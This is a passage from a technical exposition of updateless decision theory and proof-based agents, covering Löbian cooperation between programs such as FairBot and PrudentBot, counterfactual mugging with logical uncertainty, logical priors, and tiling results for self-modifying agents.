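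FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, avoids both problems. The short proof that two FairBots cooperate treats them as one program, but the result also holds if they are written differently. For two differently written FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

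1. From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof of this result. Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent from outside, because each is programmed to respond to a proof of cooperation and not to a proof of defection. Löb's theorem makes the five-and-ten agent take the $5 in the same way, since that agent responds to a proof that the $5 is better. Whether the self-fulfilling proof helps or harms the agent depends on what the programmer told it to look for.

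The two FairBots don't need to use the same theory to cooperate. One that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA+1, because both theories prove everything PA proves. A FairBot whose theory is sound never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues defend exploiting such opponents with a deliberately silly example in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. Someone with a cold could cooperate with the virus by going out and infecting other people, and the virus could defect by mutating and putting its host in the hospital. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return.

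Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass, and PrudentBot cooperates with them. The test needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails. PA cannot prove that the search fails, because that would also prove PA's consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could not cooperate even with itself.

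### Proofs of limited length

These programs consult an oracle, so nobody can run them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a FairBot that searches only for proofs of up to about k characters and defects if it finds none. Two such programs cooperate when k is very large, but the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all predicted defection at first, as he had. Defection seems right because each program needs proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so both searches seem bound to run out.

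Critch's version of Löb's theorem shows that the FairBots cooperate. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters (in symbols, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)). If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For the FairBots, p(k) is the statement that two of them with limit k cooperate, and f(k) is k. The theorem also covers differently written agents with different limits, provided both limits are large enough.

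Two such FairBots form a program equilibrium, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a set of programs where no player can do better by changing only their own. A player who switches to a program that defects loses the other FairBot's cooperation.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) re-proves the cooperation result in the proof checker Lean. Critch had assumed that a proof system can verify one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length grows in proportion to the first. The paper replaces this assumption with a theorem for a specific extension of PA, in which the second proof's length grows at most as a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the first. This bound is enough because the argument only has to verify proofs much shorter than k. Proving the theorem took 96,000 of the roughly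 159,000 lines of Lean.

They also corrected a claim that Critch and two coauthors published in 2022, that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. If it finds one, the premise "DIMCID cooperates" is false, which makes the implication true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the implication is therefore provable when k, the limit on proof length, is large, so DIMCID defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. Experts in the field had missed this spurious counterfactual, which is like the one about the $10 bill.

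Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The outcome of its game against the bounded FairBot was an open problem, which Duclaux and colleagues solved by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. This turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. The chain of worlds gives the same result for the unbounded versions.

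### The cost of proving that a search failed

PrudentBot could use PA+1 to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proof length is limited, there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit. They show that a larger limit is sometimes necessary by considering a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound system has no such proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate. So the search fails, the program defects, and any proof that it defects must be longer than k characters.

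This leaves some games undecided. One opponent searches for a proof that the program it faces is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against the bounded FairBot, its search fails, so it cooperates. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove this within k characters, and the proof must show that a search of length k fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open question about how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction. For this reason, 9 of the 78 pairings among twelve of the programs remain undecided.

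So a predictor that relies on proofs may fail to predict an agent correctly even if it knows the agent's entire code and the agent's action is simple and certain. It is easy to confirm that a proof search succeeded by exhibiting the proof, but confirming that a search failed may take more resources than the search itself.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that are given only a probability for each program their opponent might be. A proof about one possible opponent then no longer guarantees safety, because the actual opponent may be a different program. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated if they assigned at least 80% probability to opponents they would cooperate with under full information. Every simulated population ended in mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and every population reached full cooperation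 when it removed 48%. These figures assume that FairBot does not find the proofs whose length is still an open question.

Competitors who had to write working programs used proof less. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing code was so fragile in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organizers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to run their opponents instead.

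## Observations, policies and the meaning of "updateless"

None of the formal agents described so far observes anything. Slepnev's program A takes no input, and modal UDT picks one action in one universe whose code it knows. Dai's agent, by contrast, received a string X of everything it had seen, and it weighed many world programs by a prior. The proof-based versions made "logical consequences" exact but did little to formalize "updateless", because their agents have nothing to update on. An updating agent and an updateless one would act alike in these problems.

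A programmer can easily add observations back by giving A an argument and having U run through several possible histories and return their average utility. The weights in the average serve as a prior. But the programmer then has to decide exactly what A is choosing when it could have received a different input, and whether anything A learns may change the weights.

### From outputs to policies

Dai's 2009 procedure, which later writers call UDT 1.0, chooses an output for the input it has received. McAllister defines the expected utility of output Y on input X as the sum, over all execution histories E, of M(X, Y, E) times the utility of E. X only identifies which output the agent is choosing and does not remove any world program from the sum. UDT 1.0 is therefore already updateless about observations.

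Dai soon found a problem that this procedure does not solve. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. The copy with number 1 has to ask what its choice of A implies about the other copy:

- Suppose it implies that the other copy also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that the other chooses B. Both options then pay nothing.
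- Suppose it implies that the other copy chooses B. By symmetry, both options then pay $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well choose A. The other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A.

In UDT 1.1, Dai's repaired version of his procedure, the agent picks a whole mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at its own input. Two of the four mappings pay $10 here. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they pick the same mapping, for example "A on 1, B on 2", which gives them different outputs.

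Modal UDT shows the same contrast. In the UDT 1.0 version, each copy searches for proofs about its own output and tries A first. In the UDT 1.1 version, the agent searches for proofs about mappings and starts with "A on both". A hand calculation on the chain of worlds gives:

| World | UDT 1.0: copies 1 and 2 | Payoff | UDT 1.1: copies 1 and 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, A | $0 | A, A | $0 |
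| 1 | B, B | $0 | A, B | $10 |
| 2 and up | A, A | $0 | A, B | $10 |

From world 2 on, each UDT 1.0 copy takes A because it has proved that A leads to $0 and found nothing better.

One participant in a discussion of the example argued that the example does not refute UDT 1.0, because someone could build a UDT 1.0 agent whose intuition module links the two outputs correctly. Another called this cheating, since the designer picks the strategies and then calls them intuition. Both have a point. The modal copies get $10 at every world if copy 1 tries A first and copy 2 tries B first, but only because the designer solved the problem by choosing that order.

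A game from a later discussion shows what the agent gains from considering mappings. An experimenter tells each of two copies of an agent which of two buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. Each copy wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. A UDT 1.0 agent that has been told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what happens if every copy told to press button 1 obeys. It can't easily find one, because the payoff also depends on a copy that may have been told to press button 2. A UDT 1.1 agent can easily prove that the mapping "press the button you are told to press" pays $500.

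By the tests set out earlier, the prose was ambiguous, because "the best output" fits both versions and they lead to different actions. Noticing this didn't require provability logic. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, and he found the counterexample through informal argument.

His repair works when all the agents have the same code and preferences. If two differently written agents receive the labels ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2, they may order the labels differently, and so they may break the tie differently.

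### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The standard example of updateless choice is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. Omega truthfully tells the agent that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

An agent that updates compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. UDT pays. As a universe program, the problem looks like this:

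```
def U():
    if A("tails") == "pay":
        return 0.5 * 10000 + 0.5 * (-100)
    else:
        return 0
```

PA proves from this code that paying leads to 4,950 and refusing to 0, so a proof-based agent pays. The agent is updateless because U contains both branches, with a prior fixed by the programmer, and the agent has no instruction to delete the heads branch when it hears "tails".

The answer depends on what that prior contains. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Another reader asked why an agent already facing Omega should still use a prior from before it knew which being it would meet. Under UDT, the agent keeps its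 prior, but UDT does not specify which moment that prior should come from.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would give up $100 in the even case. Nesov wanted to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not.

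The proof-based agent has this intuition built in:

```
def U():
    if the 10,000th digit of pi is odd:
        return 10000 if A("even") == "pay" else 0
    else:
        return -100 if A("even") == "pay" else 0
```

PA can calculate that the digit is 8, so it proves that paying leads to −100 and refusing to 0, and the agent refuses. Choosing a whole mapping does not help, because PA already rules out the $10,000 branch. The low worlds in the chain do not help either, because PA's proof means the digit is 8 at every world, even world 0. The agent never conditions on an observation, but its theory in effect includes an update on the digit before the agent compares any actions.

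Making the agent too weak to calculate the digit does not fix this. If Slepnev's 2010 agent has a limit too short for the calculation, it can still prove that refusing leads to 0, since that holds whether the digit is odd or even. It cannot prove any particular utility for paying, so it ignores that action and refuses. To pay, it would have to give each parity some weight, but the theorems it proves do not supply those weights.

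Slepnev later remarked that PA is "already updateful", since proving a sentence amounts to learning something. He suspected that building updateless reasoning on PA might be futile and that something else might have to replace first-order logic, but he had no idea what.

It is also unclear what Omega is supposed to calculate. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov's Omega finds the part of the agent's program that tests the digit, replaces the result, and runs the altered program. Dai asked whether Nesov would also pay if the coin were the parity of 0. He argued that, given an agent's code, there is no objective answer to what it would do if 1 were even, or if an odd digit of pi were even. The answer depends on how Omega is written, and an agent that knew this would rewrite itself to get the reward. Omega could instead calculate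 what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit is even. That question has an objective answer, because Omega can run the agent's code on that input.

Nesov replied that the surgery is easy when the fact enters the agent's reasoning in one place, and gets harder as more of the reasoning depends on the fact. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an extreme example. If the agent chooses its policy using the singular-value decomposition of a matrix, a standard way of factoring it, it makes no sense to ask what the agent would choose if there were no such decomposition.

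Dai also suggested a way for an agent to pay without caring about impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by altering the agent's code, an agent that calculates "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the altered copy. This is ordinary uncertainty about which situation it is in. The proof-based agent does not have this uncertainty, because it treats whatever PA proves about digits as certain.

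### The case for a logical prior

The main argument for paying even when the digit is obvious comes from Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012):

1. An AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor program, which will be able to calculate it.
2. The successor will face the logical version of the mugging, and the AI receives the resulting utility.
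3. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor should pay.
4. Making it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

An AI that gives each parity a 50% chance will take this bet. If a decision theory should always do what it would have committed itself to doing, the successor should pay too, even though to the successor this looks like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this startling. Paying seems to require a "logical prior", fixed when the AI is built, that still gives weight to worlds the AI has since proved impossible.

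One participant thought that the agent should not pay in the logical case, because a mathematical discovery differs from an ordinary observation. In UDT, seeing that a coin landed tails tells the agent where it is in a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas a mathematical discovery changes the agent's view of the collection itself, and so of how good each strategy is.

Later in 2012, Fallenstein wrote down a concrete prior over logical statements. It starts with all sentences of PA up to an astronomically large length. A "logical world" is any way of labeling each of these sentences true or false. Fallenstein discarded every labeling that PA refutes within an even larger but still finite list of theorems, and gave the remaining ones equal probability. The agent then works like this:

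1. List all mappings from inputs to outputs.
2. If some mapping has probability 0, use it at once. This is the chicken rule.
3. Otherwise, calculate the expected utility of each mapping from the probabilities conditional on the agent using it.
4. Choose the best mapping and apply it to the input.

This is UDT 1.1 with a definition in place of the intuition module. Step 2 never takes effect, because PA is sound and so never refutes the true labeling. But the agent is uncertain only because the list of theorems is finite. For a fixed agent, a long enough list would include a simulation of the agent, and every mapping except the one it really uses would get probability 0. The length of the list also determines which digits of pi count as known. For counterfactual mugging, Fallenstein suggested keeping the definition of a logical world and replacing the equal probabilities with a better prior.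 A critic thought the model avoided the hard part, which was reconciling the probabilities from short proofs with the certainties from long ones. Fallenstein answered that the aim was only to understand what maximizing expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean.

Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a different construction, which he worked out mostly with Christiano. The agent gives weights to several theories, some of which may be inconsistent, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". Within each theory, it samples random proofs with a probability that depends on their length. The probability that action a leads to utility u is the share of proofs of "A() = a → U() = u" among all sampled proofs that give some utility for a. Slepnev hoped that spurious implications would get little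 weight, because their proofs have to simulate the agent. Eisenstat's example, in which the wrong implication has the shorter proof, counts against this.

With equal weights on the two theories, this agent would treat a straight bet on the billionth digit as a coin toss, even if it had time to calculate the digit. Slepnev therefore let it choose a program to run instead of an action, and called the result UDT 1.5. The program "calculate the digit, then bet on it" wins under both theories, so the agent chooses it for the straight bet. In the mugging, the agent chooses a program that pays. This is the behavior Slepnev wanted, but it depends on somebody supplying suitable weights for the theories.

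Demski proposed another prior in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016). It draws random sentences one at a time and keeps each one unless provability logic shows that it conflicts with those already kept. When an agent with this prior learns that PA proves a constraint, for example that exactly one of several sentences is true, its probabilities come to satisfy the constraint. It makes no difference whether the agent's own theorem prover or another computer found the proof. Demski had not shown that the probabilities become consistent with each other as more proofs arrive.

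### How early to choose

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve over time, instead of defining a special prior. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy for turning the better beliefs available at the later time n into an action. It then runs the inductor up to time n and follows the policy.

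In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate by time f(n). The method also handles the five-and-ten problem and the case where an agent can simulate its predictor. But Demski believes it fails on Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing.

The result depends on how early f makes the agent choose its policy. If the agent chooses too late, it already knows the digit and refuses to pay. If it chooses too early, its beliefs may be so poor that it commits to a terrible policy. With a more slowly growing f, the agent will also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but Demski says one then has to "accept crazier possibilities". His theory doesn't specify how slowly f should grow, and he calls policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight".

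Another of his examples shows that the starting information matters as well as the time. A creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it can choose to plant. If its initial axioms describe the agent itself, it may infer its own existence before choosing, and planting then seems to make it worse off for no benefit.

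A commenter thought that human intuitions should decide what an AI is updateless about, because an AI that updates on too little may hand control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates on too much may miss chances to cooperate.

### Which prior, and whose policy

More recent criticism concerns how long an agent should keep relying on its prior. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega returns a week after the mugging and asks for another $100, explaining that the request is based on the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the calculation is the same and UDT pays again. After a year of weekly visits, the agent has paid $5,200 over one toss that it knows it lost. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, grants that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". Open-minded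 versions let the agent change some of its probabilities without updating fully on the evidence.

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that an updateless agent is afraid of information. He says it learns by reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. For example, suppose one envelope holds $100, another costs $10,000 to open, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An agent whose prior links the envelopes to the calculation will choose the policy of calculating first and then opening the one with $100. A critic replied that the hard part is deciding in advance which later information may affect one's actions. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and may then fail to coordinate.

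Someone else suggested updating on calculations but not on observations. This rule gives an agent no reason to avoid thinking, and a proof-based agent with a fixed, averaged U already follows it, since it pays when the problem uses a physical coin and refuses when it uses a digit of pi. The critic doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and thought other agents might gain by ignoring the distinction.

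*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* raises a different difficulty, with policies. Omega has a numbered list of all programs of a certain kind and picks one at random. Omega runs that program with the program's own number as both inputs, and fills the opaque box if the program takes one box. The player is also a program on the list. It receives its own number and the number of the program Omega picked, and chooses one box or both.

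If the two numbers are equal, Omega ran the player's own code on the same input, so it seems the player should take one box. But a programmer who wants to maximize the player's expected winnings should write a program that always takes both, because Omega's choice of program does not depend on the one submitted and taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The expected gain is $1,000 divided by the number of programs, and one reader dismissed the puzzle because that sum is unimaginably small.

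A commenter's version with only two programs, b and c, makes the gain larger. Both take two boxes when the numbers differ. When the numbers are equal, they may act differently:

| b, on equal numbers | c, on equal numbers | Average payoff when b plays |
|---|---|---|
| one box | two boxes | $500,500 |
| two boxes | one box | $501,000 |
| two boxes | two boxes | $1,000 |

The programmer compares the top two rows. The list always contains one program of each kind, so submitting the one that takes both boxes gains $500. If b instead works out what would follow if its own output were different while c stayed the same, it compares the top row with the bottom one, and taking both boxes loses $499,500. The two comparisons illustrate the earlier distinction between replacing an agent with another program and supposing that the same agent acts otherwise.

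Another commenter held that UDT 1.1 gives the programmer's answer because it chooses the best response to all pairs of numbers before it looks at its own pair. That does not follow from McAllister's formula. The formula uses the probability of each history if the algorithm implements the mapping f, but it does not specify whether an algorithm with a different mapping is a different program on Omega's list or the same program with a different output. That depends on M.

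## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot simply trust its successor

An agent that chooses a policy in advance gains little if it later rewrites itself to follow a different one. Supporters of UDT expect that a UDT agent would not want to do this. An agent that follows causal decision theory would want to if it could edit its own code before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined it. It would make itself take one box, because the edit would cause the million to be there. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call a theory that recommends switching to a different theory "in some sense inconsistent". UDT already tells the agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to, so the agent should not need to make commitments or build a different kind of successor.

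A design "tiles" if an agent built that way does not want to change it in later versions of itself, so the design repeats from one version to the next. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) gives the study of rationality as one reason to care about tiling, because tiling constrains decision theories. The claim that UDT tiles stayed informal for a long time, and Demski and his coauthors knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT before theirs.

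### A rule that asks for proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* examines whether an agent that acts on proofs can trust its successor. As Fallenstein states their rule, the agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof of "a → G" in its theory T, where G is the statement that the agent's goal is achieved. Like a satisficer, such an agent is safe from spurious counterfactuals.

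Suppose one available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Let c stand for "the successor takes action c".

1. Before it builds the successor, the agent needs a proof in T that doing so leads to G.
2. The agent usually can't predict what the successor will do, since the successor will think longer and know more. So it needs an argument that covers every action c the successor might take.
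3. From the successor's code, T proves that the successor takes c only if T proves c → G. In symbols, this is c → □(c → G).
4. To get from there to G, the agent needs □(c → G) → (c → G) for every c. In words, whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(c → G) → (c → G) only if T also proves c → G.
6. So the successor's habit of acting only on proofs gives the agent no extra reason to trust it. The agent still has to prove c → G separately for every action the successor might take.

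An agent that demands proof of its successor's safety faces the Löbian obstacle. According to Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, this obstacle can prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites, not just those whose safety is hard to prove.

For example, suppose the successor uses PA and has two actions, a harmful one that ruins the goal and a safe one that achieves it. It checks the harmful action first. The chain of worlds shows what it does once somebody has built it:

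| World | First "yes" | Successor's action | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | harmful → G | harmful | no |
| 1 and up | safe → G | safe | yes |

The successor in fact takes the safe action, but PA cannot rule out world 0, where the successor "proves" that the harmful action achieves the goal G. An agent that also uses PA therefore can't prove that building this successor leads to G, so it does not build the successor.

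If the successor checks the safe action first, it takes that action at every world. PA then proves that the successor will achieve the goal, and the agent can build it. So the obstacle still allows some successors with the same theory, but it prevents the agent from approving one merely because it acts only on proofs. The agent has no other argument available when it cannot work through the successor's choices itself.

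### Three successors, each with a weaker theory

An agent that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can make the missing step from "PA proves c → G" to c → G, provided a calculation can check whether the goal was achieved. Suppose PA proved c → G and this were false. Then the successor took c and the goal failed. PA could prove both facts from the record of what happened, so PA would be inconsistent, which contradicts the added axiom. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses PA.

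The same argument works at every level, but each successor has to use a weaker theory than the agent that builds it:

| Agent | Its theory | Strongest theory in the series it can trust this way |
|---|---|---|
| original agent | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| first successor | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| second successor | PA+1 | PA |
| third successor | PA | none |

The third successor can't use this argument to approve anything, not even a copy of itself. If the original agent starts with PA+1000, the chain is longer but still ends. Later agents are also less capable. The third successor, for instance, could no longer carry out PrudentBot's check on its opponent, because that check needs PA+1.

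Löb's theorem also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. There, the agent's code made "if P is provable, then P" provable for a misleading statement P, and by the theorem this made P itself provable. Here, the agent wants to prove "if S is provable, then S" for many statements S that it has not proved, but by the same theorem it can do so only where it can also prove S. A designer can often remove the unwanted proof of P by changing the order in which the agent searches for proofs, but no search order will make a consistent theory prove that all its own theorems are true.

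### Attempts to get round the obstacle

Giving the agent more trust in its later versions, the obvious remedy, causes a different failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day, and each day it presses unless it can prove that a later version will. It also accepts whatever its later versions prove. It can then reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent need not press it today. The same reasoning works every day, so no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. In their model, naive approaches run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

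Some proof-based agents do tile if they know enough about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that this works for meliorizers, agents that abandon a fallback only for something provably better, when they can prove "some basic nice properties" of their environment. He shows that causal graphs (networks that represent what causes what) with a particular structure qualify.

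James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes what the agent has to prove. In its setup, a program may have to decide whether to take some chocolate or to accept another program as its successor. Under the paper's first definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. If the program accepts exactly those successors it can prove good, then to prove itself good it needs "if Y is provably good, then Y is good" for every successor Y, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

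Payor's new definition requires only that every successor Y a program accepts is *provably* good, in this same sense. The program now has to prove only "if Y is provably good, then Y is provably good", which is trivial. So it can prove that it is good, and it accepts a copy of itself.

The drawback is that the agent no longer proves what it originally set out to prove. Anyone who trusts the proofs can go from "provably good" to "good" at each step and conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate, but the agent cannot draw that conclusion within its own theory. This may not matter if the proof is meant for a designer who already trusts PA, because the chain is in fact safe if PA is sound.

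Keeping part of the agent fixed could also avoid part of the problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, because the Löbian obstacle adds a lot of difficulty. Such an agent may still become very capable, but nobody would have shown that it would leave the fixed part alone if it could edit it.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to every modification. This could work well for a specific property, such as a program never writing outside its own memory, because checking a finished proof is routine. The obstacle returns only if a modification replaces the proof checker and the old checker has to establish that everything the new one accepts will be true.

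### From proof to expected utility

*Understanding Trust* drops the requirement of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no positive result about tiling. Demski and colleagues give one for agents that maximize expected utility, in theorems they call "mathematical sketches".

In this setup, some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to give certain responses to certain other observations. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to. An earlier version of the agent trusts a later version if, given the opportunity to modify the later version, it does not prefer to do so.

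The easiest case is UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. The paper assumes Policy Fairness, the condition that two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. This resembles the requirement that a problem be extensional, but it concerns what the agent expects rather than what PA proves. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

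Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because a single calculation determines every choice and no version of the agent has to trust another. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which is that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

UDT 1.0 fits this better because it chooses one response at a time. But it has a good reason to modify itself when its responses are badly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to choose red, red has the higher expected value. Such an agent would rather press green and rewrite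 its second response to green, which earns it $10.

A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when judged separately. Together with Policy Fairness, this assumption implies that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The paper criticizes this theorem too, since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

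### The main theorem and its assumptions

The third theorem makes the agent reason about its decision procedure. It needs five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the new response is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the policy already contained the forced response.
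- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent learns only that its later response will be the one from the best pair of responses. It then expects at least as much utility as that best pair would bring.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response which looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.

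The proof compares an arbitrary self-modifying action with the best action that leaves the agent alone:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying action is worth as much as its twin together with the forced later response.
2. This is one possible pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much from some ordinary action now if its later response is whatever belongs to the best pair.
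4. By Action Coordination, "whatever belongs to the best pair" can be replaced by "whatever UDT 1.0 chooses".
5. The agent already knows that it will do what UDT 1.0 chooses, so this condition adds nothing. The ordinary action is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one.

The agent doesn't need to know its later action or have a proof that everything its successor believes is true. But the theorem shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may still do so if modifying itself and leaving itself unchanged are equally good.

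Faith in Joint Argmax assumes much of the trust that Löb's theorem made unavailable. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, so the agent's probability distribution has to describe itself. They cite a framework by Christiano and others that allows this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

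### What remains unproved

As in policy selection, poor early beliefs are also a problem for an agent with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to ignore its early beliefs when it has no reason to stick to them, and they illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

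If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the tosses and pays. So UDT acts as if it had updated exactly when Omega's prediction takes the evidence into account. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that extra conditions on logical induction could produce similar behavior for mathematical beliefs and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

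A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the strongest assumption. It first allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε and shows that no self-modification then looks better by more than ε. If the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from its payoffs, the average error tends to zero.

This requires a further condition, such as assuming that the agent's response to one observation is statistically independent of its response to the other. Without that assumption, the agent can limit itself to cases where its preferred action is best whatever its other response is, but it may then miss the best outcome overall. It can also commit to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This requires each pair to have a stable average payoff whenever the agent tries it. The version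 of Troll Bridge in which the troll punishes exploration violates this condition, because the payoff of crossing depends on why the agent crosses.

The new guarantee also covers only a long-run average, so the agent may sometimes strictly prefer to modify itself, and a single irreversible change could end the chain. Each modification still affects only one response. The paper does not settle what happens when the successor has its own learning system, so that the two agents may value the same choice differently.

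All these theorems use one set of beliefs to evaluate both the earlier and the later version of the agent. In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls UDT's need for a supplied prior "a real cost", and thinks it is especially serious when the parties may not share the same concepts, as with humans and AIs. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training program MATS, perfecting decision theory is now a lower priority for him. He now studies agents that update, and asks when one logical inductor should trust another.

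## Whether the failures belong to the theory or to the formalism

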